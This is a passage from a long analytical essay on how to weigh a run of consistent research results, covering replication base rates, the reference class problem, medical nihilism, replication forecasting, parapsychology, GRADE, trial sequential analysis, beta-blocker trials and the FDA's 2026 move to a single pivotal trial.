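The five agreeing trials belong to many classes. They are published biomedical findings, drug trials, small trials, trials of blood pressure drugs, and perhaps manufacturer-funded trials. Each class has its own replication record, and nothing in the trials shows which record to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

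Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. He answers that a probability is always relative to a condition, so the sixth trial has no single probability of success. It has one probability given that it is a drug trial and another given that it is a trial of a blood pressure drug, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which one to act on.

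The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but narrow classes contain few cases. If seven of ten earlier blood pressure drugs had succeeded in a large trial, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 35% to 93%. Narrow classes can also overlap. Suppose 70% of blood pressure drugs succeed, but only 40% of drugs whose early trials were all company-funded do. Neither figure determines the rate for drugs in both classes. Reichenbach thought no rule could settle such a case and the only remedy was to collect data on those drugs.

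### One run of trials, two base rates

Suppose the first five trials of the drug were all significantly positive, and a forecaster wants the probability that the next one will be too. In the Brazilian project, 20% of single laboratory findings were significant again when other laboratories repeated them. Each of those findings had already succeeded once, so the first drug trial corresponds to the original finding and only the other four are new information. If the forecaster treats the 20% as one imaginary success and four imaginary failures, the beta formula gives (1 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 56%. If findings differ little in their chance of replicating, the base rate deserves more weight. Treating it as ten imaginary successes and forty imaginary failures gives 14/54, or 26%.

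The other base rate comes from bodies of randomised trials. In LeLorier and colleagues' data, the large trial was significantly positive in 13 of the 19 cases (68%) where the earlier meta-analysis was. Much like the blood pressure drug, those treatments already had several trials with a favourable pooled result. The drug is in this class because of its five trials, so they can't also raise the forecast above 68%.

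| Starting rate | What the rate already reflects | Trials still to add | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, single laboratory findings | One significant result | Four | 56%, or 26% if findings differ little |
| 68%, bodies of randomised trials | A positive pooled result | None | 68% |
| 68%, with the run counted twice | A positive pooled result | Five, by mistake | 84% |

The second row is the better starting point for a drug, because its cases are the same kind of study and followed a similar run of studies. It is still a rough one, because it comes from only 19 outcomes and researchers run large trials mainly where some doubt remains.

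### Counting the same bias twice

A forecaster can also count the flaws in studies twice, by using a replication rate that already reflects them and then discounting for them again. In LeLorier and colleagues' sample, 20 of the 40 large-trial results were significantly positive, so the odds of a positive result were even before considering the meta-analysis. A positive meta-analysis raised them to 13 to 6, a factor of about 2.2. In theory, five sound trials with 80% power, all positive, would favour a real effect by millions to one. The factor of 2.2 is much smaller because it reflects any flaws in those meta-analyses, including publication bias and weak methods, as well as chance in the large trials and real differences between patients.

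Suppose a reader of the five drug trials starts from 68%, worries about publication bias and halves the odds, which lowers the forecast to 52%. But publication bias had also affected the meta-analyses behind the 68%, so the reader has discounted for it twice.

There are two consistent ways to make the forecast. One is to start from the success rate of treatments before any trials, then weigh the trials with a full allowance for their flaws. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, for example, five positive results count as 7 to 1 evidence. The other is to start from the record of similar bodies of trials and adjust only for how this one differs from the typical member. The forecast should go up if all five trials registered their analyses in advance and most of the earlier ones did not, and down if the funnel plot is more lopsided than usual. The second method is easier, but published reports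 of replication rates seldom describe how biased the typical study was, so the size of the adjustment is usually a guess.

### Bird: low replication rates without bad science

A low base rate can mean that researchers do poor work or that they test unlikely ideas. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, argues that the second explanation accounts for much of the trouble in psychology and clinical medicine. The argument has four steps:

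1. Most of the hypotheses that researchers test in these fields are false.
2. A well-run test at the usual threshold still accepts 5% of false hypotheses.
3. When false hypotheses greatly outnumber true ones, those 5% make up a large share of all positive results.
4. False positives usually fail when somebody repeats the study, so many replications will fail even if every original study was sound.

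Bird's example is a careful scientist, Professor S, who works in a new field where only 10% of her hypotheses are true. Her tests are right 95% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. By the same arithmetic that Ioannidis used, only 68% of her positive results are true. Anyone who infers from failed replications that she is careless commits the base rate fallacy, judging a case by a test result while ignoring how common the condition is.

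Bird supports the first premise by comparing medicine with physics. Physicists expected to find the Higgs boson because a very well-confirmed theory predicted it. The Alzheimer's drug bapineuzumab depended on the theory that amyloid plaques cause the disease, which researchers disputed, and on the further guess that an antibody to the plaques would help patients. Bird also describes a feedback effect, in which a false positive becomes the model for new hypotheses. For example, a study finding that powerful poses make people feel more powerful drew on an earlier finding that smiling makes people happier, and that earlier finding later failed to replicate.

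If Bird is right, better conduct will reduce failed replications but won't eliminate them. More powerful studies would not help Professor S much, since perfect power would raise her share of true findings only from 68% to 69%. Lowering her significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056 would help more, bringing her share of false findings down to 5%.

In *Misunderstanding the replication crisis* (2023), Twardy, who led one of the forecasting teams in the SCORE project, objects that Bird's abstract merely states the problem, which Ioannidis had already described. The objection is fair about the arithmetic, but Ioannidis did not make Bird's main claim, which is about blame.

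A more serious objection is that Bird's first premise is hard to check. He admits that calculating the share of true hypotheses from replication results would be circular, so he relies on indirect considerations. But he also cites an estimate that 10% of the hypotheses tested in psychology are true, and that estimate was made using the results of a large replication project.

Professor S's field also doesn't look much like real ones. If other scientists repeated her positive results with equally accurate tests, about 66% of the replications would succeed. For that rate to fall to 49%, the rate in the SCORE project, only about 5% of her hypotheses could be true, and to match the Brazilian 20%, only about 1% could be. Real studies have much less power than hers, which would account for some of the gap.

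The published record is also too positive. Only 14% of Professor S's tests would give a positive result. In the main replication paper from SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) checked every claim in a subsample of 200 papers and found that 2,747 of 3,066 (90%) were significant. If most hypotheses in a field are false, a rate that high is possible only if researchers leave out most of their negative results or turn them into positive ones. Bird does not deny that bad practice contributes, but it seems to contribute more than his example suggests.

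The argument is about single findings, and a few successful replications can overcome even a very low prior. Bird also imagines a Dr M, whose wild ideas are true one time in a thousand. After one positive result, the probability that such an idea is true is 2%. A second raises it to 27% and a third to 87%. Low priors therefore give little reason to distrust five agreeing trials, provided the trials are independent and sound.

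### Stegenga: low confidence in medical treatments

Stegenga, in *Medical Nihilism* (2018), denies that medical trials meet that condition. He argues that confidence in medical interventions should be low, even though some, such as insulin and antibiotics, work very well. The argument uses Bayes's theorem, where H is the hypothesis that a treatment is effective and E is the evidence in its favour. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, arranges it as three premises and a conclusion:

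1. P(H) is low, so a treatment is unlikely to be effective before anyone tests it.
2. P(E|H) is low, so the evidence that researchers typically find would be unlikely if the treatment were effective.
3. P(E) is high, so favourable evidence is likely whether or not the treatment works.
4. P(H|E) equals P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ P(E), so it is low.

Stegenga supports the first premise by pointing out that most diseases have complicated causes and that doctors have abandoned many treatments they once trusted. He argues for the second by noting that most measured benefits are small and that studies often contradict each other, which would be surprising if the treatments worked well. He defends the third at greatest length. He calls the methods of clinical research malleable, meaning that investigators make many choices about what to measure, whom to enrol and how to analyse the data, and that those with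 an interest in the outcome can make these choices in the treatment's favour.

Fuller (2020) points out in *Medical Nihilism by Jacob Stegenga* that the conclusion follows only for some values of "low" and "high". If low means 0.5 and high means 0.25, the formula makes it certain that the treatment works. Those values are less perverse than they sound, because a 25% rate of bias among studies would be high, while a 50% chance that a new treatment works might seem low.

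The definition of E matters just as much. Suppose that 20% of treatments are effective. If E is a small and inconsistent benefit, it might appear in 30% of effective treatments and 60% of ineffective ones. Seeing it would lower the probability of effectiveness from 20% to 11%. If E is a clear, significant benefit, it might appear in 80% of effective treatments and, because of bias, in 30% of ineffective ones. Seeing it would raise the probability to 40%. Sanavio (2026), in a review titled *Jacob Stegenga*, observes that Stegenga has to define E as evidence of poor effectiveness to make the premises fit together. Sanavio argues that this definition makes the conclusion obvious, so the theorem adds nothing.

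Fuller looked for data that could replace the vague terms. In one survey of 363 studies that tested an established medical practice, 146 found it worse than an earlier standard or than doing nothing, 138 confirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive. About half of the conclusive tests went against the practice. In another review, industry-funded studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely to be positive as other studies, so bias may explain at least 21% of the positive industry results. Fuller thinks figures like these are too rough to establish nihilism, but accepts that confidence in drugs should be lower than it usually is.

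Stegenga's appeal to abandoned treatments also risks double counting. Doctors adopted those treatments based on some evidence, so the treatments' failure rate is a guide to P(H|E) for past treatments, where E includes the biased evidence. If Stegenga uses that rate to set P(H) and then discounts the evidence because it is biased, the same bias lowers the result twice.

Howick (2018), in a review of *Medical Nihilism*, accepts Stegenga's overall argument but doubts that the methods are to blame. He worked on a systematic review of flu drugs that governments had stockpiled at great cost. From 160,000 pages of company data, the team found that the drugs barely outperformed a placebo. Stegenga cites a similar review that exposed the harms of a diabetes drug, so he too relies on careful reviews to settle disputes. Howick suggests that many recent treatments do little, since even trials that favour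 the manufacturer find only small benefits.

Devanesan (2020), in an article also called *Medical nihilism*, objects that medical hypotheses and the evidence for them are too varied for one general verdict. This is the reference class problem again. "Medical interventions" is a broad class that includes insulin, magnesium after a heart attack and the blood pressure drug, and a low average for all of them is weak evidence about a drug with five good trials.

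Unlike Bird's argument, Stegenga's would still apply to a long run of trials, because malleable methods can bias them all in the same direction. But Kastrati and colleagues found that earlier small trials made treatments look only about 5% better than mega-trials did, although the gap was far wider for COVID-19 and intensive care. Stegenga's warning is strongest for small trials done in a hurry.

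### Whether anyone can tell in advance

If experts could recognise which findings will hold up, the choice of reference class would matter less. In the Brazilian project, 70 researchers read summaries of the experiments and estimated the chance that each would replicate. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the replication evidence and 0.44 with whether the combined replications were significant in the original direction. By a rough conversion, the researchers would have rated a randomly chosen successful experiment above a randomly chosen failed one about 80% of the time. This figure is imprecise because only nine experiments succeeded.

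SCORE, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find faster ways of judging research, tested forecasts on a larger scale. Its researchers sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 social and behavioural science journals, and tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of them. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. Even so, only 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the new result was significant and showed the original pattern. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

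The thirteen criteria gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original result with the new one, which favours success because the original was always positive. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval.

Grouping studies by discipline did little to improve forecasts. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Someone forecasting an economics result would have done about as well with the overall rate of 49% as with the economics rate.

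Forecasters who looked at individual claims did better. One SCORE team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcomes. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before making their estimates. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, given one claim that replicated and one that did not, both teams rated the first higher 76% of the time. Replication Markets correctly predicted whether a claim would replicate 73% of the time, and repliCATS 68%. These figures come from only 37 replications, but The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were also right about three-quarters of the time across 132.

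Automated systems did worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that three systems built for SCORE could not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. A later public competition, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), scored forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes for training.

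In the third round, which used research on health behaviour, only eight of the 15 teams beat the 50% guess. The claims they rated highest replicated 61% of the time and those they rated lowest 29%, so the ratings still helped to distinguish claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. But the overall replication rate fell from 52% and 55% in the first two rounds to 46% in the third, and the Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had anchored on the earlier rates. They may have made the simplest reference class mistake, which is to apply one field's base rate to another.

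A forecast that is right 73% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If experts were equally good at judging drug trials, which nobody has shown, a favourable opinion would raise the 68% for the blood pressure drug to about 85%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 45%. A sound replication with 80% power shifts the odds much more, raising them by a factor of 32 if it succeeds and lowering them by a factor of about 5 if it fails. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that markets had some skill in predicting whether classic psychology experiments would replicate, but that repeating the studies was far more informative.

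### Parapsychology

The hardest case for anyone who trusts consistent results is a long run of positive results for a claim that almost no scientist believes. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, in which future events seemed to influence people's present behaviour. In one of them, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Bem and colleagues later pooled 90 experiments of this kind from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The average effect was only 0.09 standard deviations, but the p-value was about one in ten billion. They calculated that the data were about 5 billion times as probable if the effect was real as if it was not.

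Most scientists were not persuaded. A low prior can justify that only if it is extremely low. Someone who gave the effect a one in a million chance and accepted the Bayes factor of 5 billion should have ended up with odds of 5,000 to 1 in its favour. In a reply to Bem's original paper, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues used a prior of one in 10²⁰ as an illustration, which would leave the effect very improbable even after the meta-analysis. Bird's comparison with physics offers some support for a very low prior, because if a well-confirmed theory raises the prior of the hypotheses it predicts, it should lower the prior of those it seems to rule out.

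A better reason for doubt is the chance that the studies share a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that selective reporting and flexible analysis would produce a literature like this one with no real effect behind it. The ratio then can't exceed 20 to 1, however many experiments agree, and a prior of one in a million rises to at most one in 50,000. On those assumptions, it was reasonable to disbelieve Bem's meta-analysis, even with a prior far less extreme than one in 10²⁰.

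The same reasoning implies that a study without the flaw, which the Transparent Psi Project was designed to be, should count for much more. Parapsychologists and their critics agreed in advance on a protocol for repeating Bem's curtain experiment, and the software recorded the data publicly as they came in. The results, published in 2023, covered about 38,000 guesses by some 2,100 people, who were right 49.89% of the time. The standard error for a sample of that size is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the result is about 12 standard errors below Bem's 53.1%. The project would also have detected a much smaller effect, such as a success rate of 51%.

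The critics' position would have been dogmatic if no result could have changed it, either because their prior was exactly zero or because they found a new flaw after every positive study. Agreeing on the protocol beforehand made it harder to keep finding new flaws. Suppose the agreed design cut the chance of a flaw to one in a thousand, so that a positive result could multiply the odds by up to 1,000. One such result could then have raised a critic's probability from one in 50,000 to about one in 50, and a second, with independent safeguards, could have raised it to about 95%. Someone who started at one in 10²⁰ would have needed at least seven such studies to consider the effect probable, so a prior that low is close to a refusal to be persuaded.

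Some parapsychologists say that sceptical experimenters suppress the effect. If they say so only after a study fails, they are protecting the claim much as defenders of the 5-HTTLPR hypothesis did. Doubters have to be consistent too. If they think the effect doesn't exist, they have to accept that ordinary research practices can produce a combined result more than six standard errors from zero across 90 experiments in 33 laboratories. They should then apply a similar discount to other psychological literatures with small average effects and similar methods, even when the conclusions are easy to believe.

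## When a settled-looking pattern should stay open

A forecast such as the 68% for the sixth blood pressure trial does not show how much evidence lies behind it, or whether one bad result would lower it sharply or hardly at all. Doctors, regulators and research funders need to know how easily a forecast would change, and whether another study would be worth its cost.

### Two claims at 90%

Suppose all eight trials of a new drug have favoured it, and 89 of 98 trials of an old drug have favoured that one. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial of either drug a 90% chance of a favourable result (9/10 for the new drug and 90/100 for the old one). Despite the new drug's perfect record, its forecast changes much more easily. If the next trial is unfavourable, the forecast falls to 82% for the new drug (9/11) and 89% for the old one (90/101). After five unfavourable results in a row,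 the forecasts would be 60% and 86%.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose mixture is unknown. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but it has more weight when the mixture is known. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted he was unsure how important the idea was.

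In the late 1970s the American philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a related idea. He called a probability resilient if no relevant fact one could learn would change it much, and measured its resilience as one minus the largest possible change. If the only thing left to learn is the result of one more trial, the resilience of the 90% is about 0.92 for the new drug and 0.99 for the old one.

Resilience depends on which new evidence one considers. In the earlier example, five trials in people under 65 left a 74% probability that the drug worked at all ages. More trials in that age group would barely change that probability. But one trial in older people, with 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive, would raise it to 99% if positive or lower it to 37% if negative. A literature can therefore look settled because researchers keep adding studies that can barely change the answer.

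Another study may not be justified even when it could easily change a probability. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before a decision never makes the expected outcome worse, but trials aren't free. Suppose a treatment for a disease that affects 10,000 people a year has a 90% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year and a 10% chance of causing 100. Treating everyone prevents 80 deaths a year on average. If a two-year trial settled the matter, doctors would drop a harmful treatment, and the average would rise to 90.

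The value of a trial can vary even when the probability that the treatment works stays at 90%. If doctors withheld the treatment from everybody during the trial, they would lose 160 expected lives and gain 10 a year afterwards, so it would take 16 years to make up the loss. If they gave it to a randomly chosen half of the patients, they would lose 80 expected lives and make up the loss in eight years. If the 10% risk were only that a free and harmless pill did nothing, the trial would have no value for this decision, because doctors would go on prescribing the pill whatever the result.

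### What a "high" grade predicts

Reviewers of medical research commonly rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They grade the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade for a risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of publication bias, or patients and treatments that differ from those of interest. They can raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

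Under the definition published in 2004, a high grade meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. Since 2011, it has meant that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. The first definition concerns resilience and the second concerns probability, but an estimate that meets one should usually meet the other, since an estimate close to the truth should change little as sound studies accumulate.

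Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested whether such grades predict later results. They started from 50 bodies of evidence in 37 Cochrane reports, each with more than eight randomised trials and a high grade from Cochrane's reviewers. From each body they took the earliest published trials, for example the first four and then the first six, to make 160 partial bodies. Thirteen professional reviewers, two to each partial body, graded these without knowing the final results. The reviewers used a version of GRADE adapted for a US government programme, which calls the bottom grade "insufficient".

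The team called an early estimate stable if it agreed with the final one on statistical significance and was similar in size, and tried three definitions of "similar". In an earlier survey, experts had expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to be stable, but only 71% to 76% were, depending on the definition. The experts had expected no more than 33% of estimates graded insufficient to be stable, but 54% were, even by the strictest definition. Only estimates with moderate grades were stable roughly as often as expected.

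When one estimate proved stable and another did not, the stable one had the higher grade only 56% to 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The SCORE forecasters reached 76% on a comparable measure when they judged which social science claims would replicate.

*The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a related abstract by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, attributes its results to grades that were generally too low. The choice of sample is another possible explanation. Every partial body of evidence came from a literature that ended with a high grade, so the sample left out early results that later collapsed and topics that never attracted good trials. Low grades were therefore bound to look too strict. For example, reviewers who gave the early magnesium trials a low grade would have been right, but a test like this would have left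 that case out.

The figure for high grades is also imprecise, because the reviewers gave so few of them. Twelve of the 17 estimates with high grades were stable, which is 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 87% that just includes the experts' 86%. Two reviewers grading the same evidence agreed only moderately, which limits how well the grades could predict anything.

The design should also have helped GRADE. The final estimate included the trials in each partial body, and the larger partial bodies, which tended to earn higher grades, made up more of it. Even so, the grades barely separated the stable estimates from the others, so the test gives little support to reading a grade as a forecast about a particular estimate. It can't show whether grades identify estimates that are close to the truth, because a flaw common to early and late trials would leave an estimate stable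 and wrong.

### Streptokinase and the cost of waiting

Doctors can also wait too long to trust a run of studies. Joseph Lau and colleagues showed this in 1992 with cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the results again each time a new trial appears. They applied it to 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, conducted between 1959 and 1988.

By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients gave a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials, with another 34,542 patients, narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Most of the trials were too small to give a significant result, so a reader who counted significant findings would have seen a weak and mixed record. In a companion paper, Elliott Antman and colleagues found that textbooks and review articles often recommended treatments years after pooled trials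 had supported them.

Two of the later trials, GISSI in 1986 and ISIS-2 in 1988, were very large. Across the two, about 370 more patients died in the control groups than in the groups that received streptokinase. Lack of treatment probably caused far more deaths outside the trials, where most patients received no such drug in those years.

The large trials did answer new questions. In GISSI, streptokinase helped most when treatment began soon after symptoms. In ISIS-2, aspirin saved about as many lives as streptokinase, and the two together saved more. If investigators had accepted the earlier evidence, they could have studied timing without an untreated group and added aspirin to streptokinase.

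Lau and colleagues, however, had the benefit of hindsight. A doctor who adopted every treatment with a significant pooled result would have been right about streptokinase and wrong about magnesium. Doctors in 1973 also had good reasons for caution, since streptokinase can cause serious bleeding and the trials differed in dose and timing.

### Trial sequential analysis

Anyone who repeats a meta-analysis after every trial gets many chances to find a significant result. If a treatment does nothing, testing the pooled result once gives a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing it five times at equal intervals raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%, and testing it twenty times raises it to about 25%.

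Investigators who check a single trial's results before it ends have the same problem, and they solve it by demanding stronger evidence at early checks. In 2008 Jørn Wetterslev, Christian Gluud and colleagues in Copenhagen adapted the solution to meta-analysis under the name trial sequential analysis. It has three steps:

1. Reviewers choose the smallest effect worth detecting and calculate how many patients one adequate trial would need.
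2. They increase that number if the treatment's effect varies between trials. If variation accounts for half of the uncertainty in the average, the number doubles. The result is the required information size.
3. They compare the pooled z-value with a threshold that falls as patients accumulate. With four equally spaced analyses, a common version requires about 4.33 at a quarter of the required size, 2.96 at half, 2.36 at three quarters and 2.01 at the end.

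A pooled result that crosses the threshold counts as firm evidence. A similar boundary marks where further trials are unlikely to find an effect of the chosen size.

Suppose 15% of heart attack patients die without streptokinase, and the smallest effect worth detecting is a reduction of one fifth. If the effect doesn't vary, 90% power then requires about 5,400 patients. The 2,432 patients studied by 1973 were 45% of that number, which puts the threshold at about 3.1. The pooled z-value was about 2.7, so under the rule the question would have stayed open. But the trials before 1986 had 6,935 patients, more than the required size, and showed a clear benefit, so streptokinase would have passed before either large trial reported. The first magnesium meta-analysis was much smaller and would have fallen far short.

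Georgina Imberger and colleagues (2016) tested trial sequential analysis on 100 Cochrane meta-analyses that had found no significant effect despite having enough patients. Seven of them would have been significant at some earlier point, with 14 false alarms in all, and the method would have prevented 13 of these. Imberger and colleagues did not measure how long it would have delayed the recognition of treatments that work.

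Cochrane's handbook advises against using such methods for a review's main conclusions. Reviewers don't control whether anybody runs another trial, and their main task is to estimate an effect, which a confidence interval does without a verdict on whether the evidence is sufficient. That verdict also depends heavily on the reviewers' assumptions. If the smallest worthwhile reduction in the streptokinase example were a tenth instead of a fifth, the required size would rise from about 5,400 patients to about 23,000. When there are few trials, the adjustment for variation between them is as uncertain as τ, for the same reason. Bayesian statisticians object that the evidence from 2,432 patients is the same however many times somebody has analyzed it.

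The method accounts only for chance, so a useless treatment could cross the threshold because of a flaw shared by the studies. It also assumes that the next patients will resemble the earlier ones. These are good reasons not to require research to stop at the threshold, but the threshold is still a useful check on early excitement.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

That assumption failed for beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. For decades doctors gave them to almost everyone who survived a heart attack. In 1999 Nick Freemantle and colleagues pooled the long-term trials, many of them from the 1970s and 1980s, and found that beta-blockers reduced the odds of death by 23% (95% confidence interval 15% to 31%).

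By then treatment had begun to change. Doctors now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours and prescribe statins and drugs against clotting, and sensitive blood tests detect much smaller heart attacks. Many patients are left with little heart damage, so they have less of the danger that beta-blockers reduce. In 2014 Sripal Bangalore and colleagues divided 60 trials by whether most patients had received modern treatment of the blockage. In the older trials, death rates were 14% lower with beta-blockers. In the newer ones they were 2% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

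Several groups then ran new trials in patients whose hearts still pumped normally or almost normally. The table gives the rate of the main outcome with beta-blockers relative to the rate without them, so a figure below 1 favours the drugs.

| Trial | Patients | Main outcome | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 5,020 | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| ABYSS, 2024 | 3,698, all already taking the drugs | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart or circulation problems | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99) |
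| REBOOT, 2025 | 8,438 | Death, heart attack or admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 5,574 | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |

REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK appeared on the same day and seemed to contradict each other. By a rough calculation, two trials of the same effect would differ this much about 5% of the time, so chance can't be ruled out. The two trials also counted different events. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, patients on beta-blockers had fewer heart attacks, but the death rates were almost the same. In ABYSS, which compared stopping the drugs with continuing them, much of the difference came from hospital admissions. Patients and doctors in all four trials knew who was taking the drugs, which could affect hospital admissions more easily than deaths.

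Later in 2025 the investigators combined individual patients' data from REDUCE-AMI, REBOOT, BETAMI-DANBLOCK and a small Japanese trial. Among 17,801 patients whose hearts pumped normally, the rate of death, heart attack or heart failure with beta-blockers was 0.97 times the rate without them (0.87 to 1.07). Some of the trials also included patients with mildly reduced pumping, and among these 1,885 patients the ratio was 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97). Routine use in the first group now has little support. The benefit in the second group is plausible because their hearts have more damage, but the estimate comes from far fewer people.

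The old trials were probably right about the patients they enrolled. Researchers had good reason to reopen the question because they could name specific changes in care that should have reduced the benefit, and the data already suggested that the benefit had shrunk. The mere possibility that the next patients will differ from the last is a much weaker reason for a new trial, because it is always present.

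### From two pivotal trials to one

Drug regulators must decide in advance how much evidence is enough. In 1962 the US Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that a drug works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took the plural to mean at least two trials. A 1997 law allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the FDA judged them sufficient. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the normal requirement. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

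If a drug does nothing, a sound trial has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour. The chance that two independent trials both produce one is 2.5% × 2.5%, or 0.0625%. Prasad and Makary express these chances as 250 and 6 false positives in 10,000.

A single larger trial could provide the same protection against chance as two smaller ones, because at a threshold of 0.000625 it would have the same false-positive rate as the pair. If the drug works and the larger trial has as many patients as two trials with 80% power combined, it would have about a 77% chance of success, compared with a 64% chance that both smaller trials succeed. But a second trial can add a result that does not depend on the first trial's design, investigators and patients.

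Suppose each trial has 80% power and a 5% chance of a flaw that makes it positive whether or not the drug works. The table shows how many of the drugs that pass would be useless.

| Requirement | Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless share of passing drugs, if 10% of tested drugs work | Useless share, if 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, no flaws possible | 2.5% | 22% | 3% |
| Two trials, no flaws possible | 0.06% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
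| One trial, 5% chance of a flaw | 7.4% | 45% | 8% |
| Two trials, 5% chance of a flaw in both | 5.1% | 41% | 7% |
| Two trials, separate 5% chances of a flaw | 0.5% | 7% | 0.8% |

A second trial removes less than a third of the false positives if it would share any flaw in the first, but more than nine tenths if its risk of a flaw is separate. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the draft guidance that followed the announcement, likewise explains that two identically designed trials may share a bias from their design, so positive results from two different designs may be more persuasive. One of its examples is a diabetes drug tested in patients whose only treatment is diet and exercise, and then in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

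Prasad and Makary argue that even four trials can mislead if they have poor control groups, doubtful outcomes or analyses planned after the event. They are right, but this is a better argument for running a different second trial than for running none. They also argue that researchers now often know how a drug works and can see its effect on the disease before the main trial, so they are no longer testing "inert substances". The last column of the table supports their case when half of the tested drugs work and the trial is sound, because only 3% of the drugs that pass would be useless. They add that a trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that FDA reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two.

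It is hard to know when the biology justifies a high prior. Magnesium and semaglutide both had plausible reasons to work. In its draft guidance, the FDA partly addresses this problem by warning that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient when a drug is unlikely to work, for instance because scientists understand the disease poorly. For sound trials of drugs with a 10% chance of working, the threshold would have to be about 0.28% to keep the share of useless drugs among those that pass at the same 3%.

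The guidance is less convincing about confirmatory evidence. This can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs, which add new information about the claim. But after a single "highly persuasive" trial, the early results that justified running it may also be enough confirmation. If the FDA has already used those results to judge how likely the drug was to work, and so how strict the threshold should be, it would be counting them twice. Early results also do little to separate the drugs that work from those that don't, because most drugs that reach a large trial have encouraging ones.

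A single trial also gives little information about how much the effect varies between settings. Estimating that variation for a prediction interval takes several trials. A single trial also leaves no backup if something goes wrong. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade article in Clinical Supply Leader, supposes a 4% chance that a problem such as badly stored medicine ruins a trial. The chance of having no intact trial is then 4% with one trial and 0.16% with two.

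The change in practice may be smaller than the announcement suggested. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66% of the new drugs the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 new drugs had most often had one supporting study. Single trials were already usual for cancer and rare diseases, so the new default matters most for common conditions. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that for diabetes or high cholesterol even one large trial may not show all the benefits and risks, because so many different people will take the drug.

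Other former officials objected to how the agency had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported it and whether anyone had consulted FDA staff, companies or patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for many years, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail. He pointed out that many of the large heart disease trials he had worked on were strong enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials.

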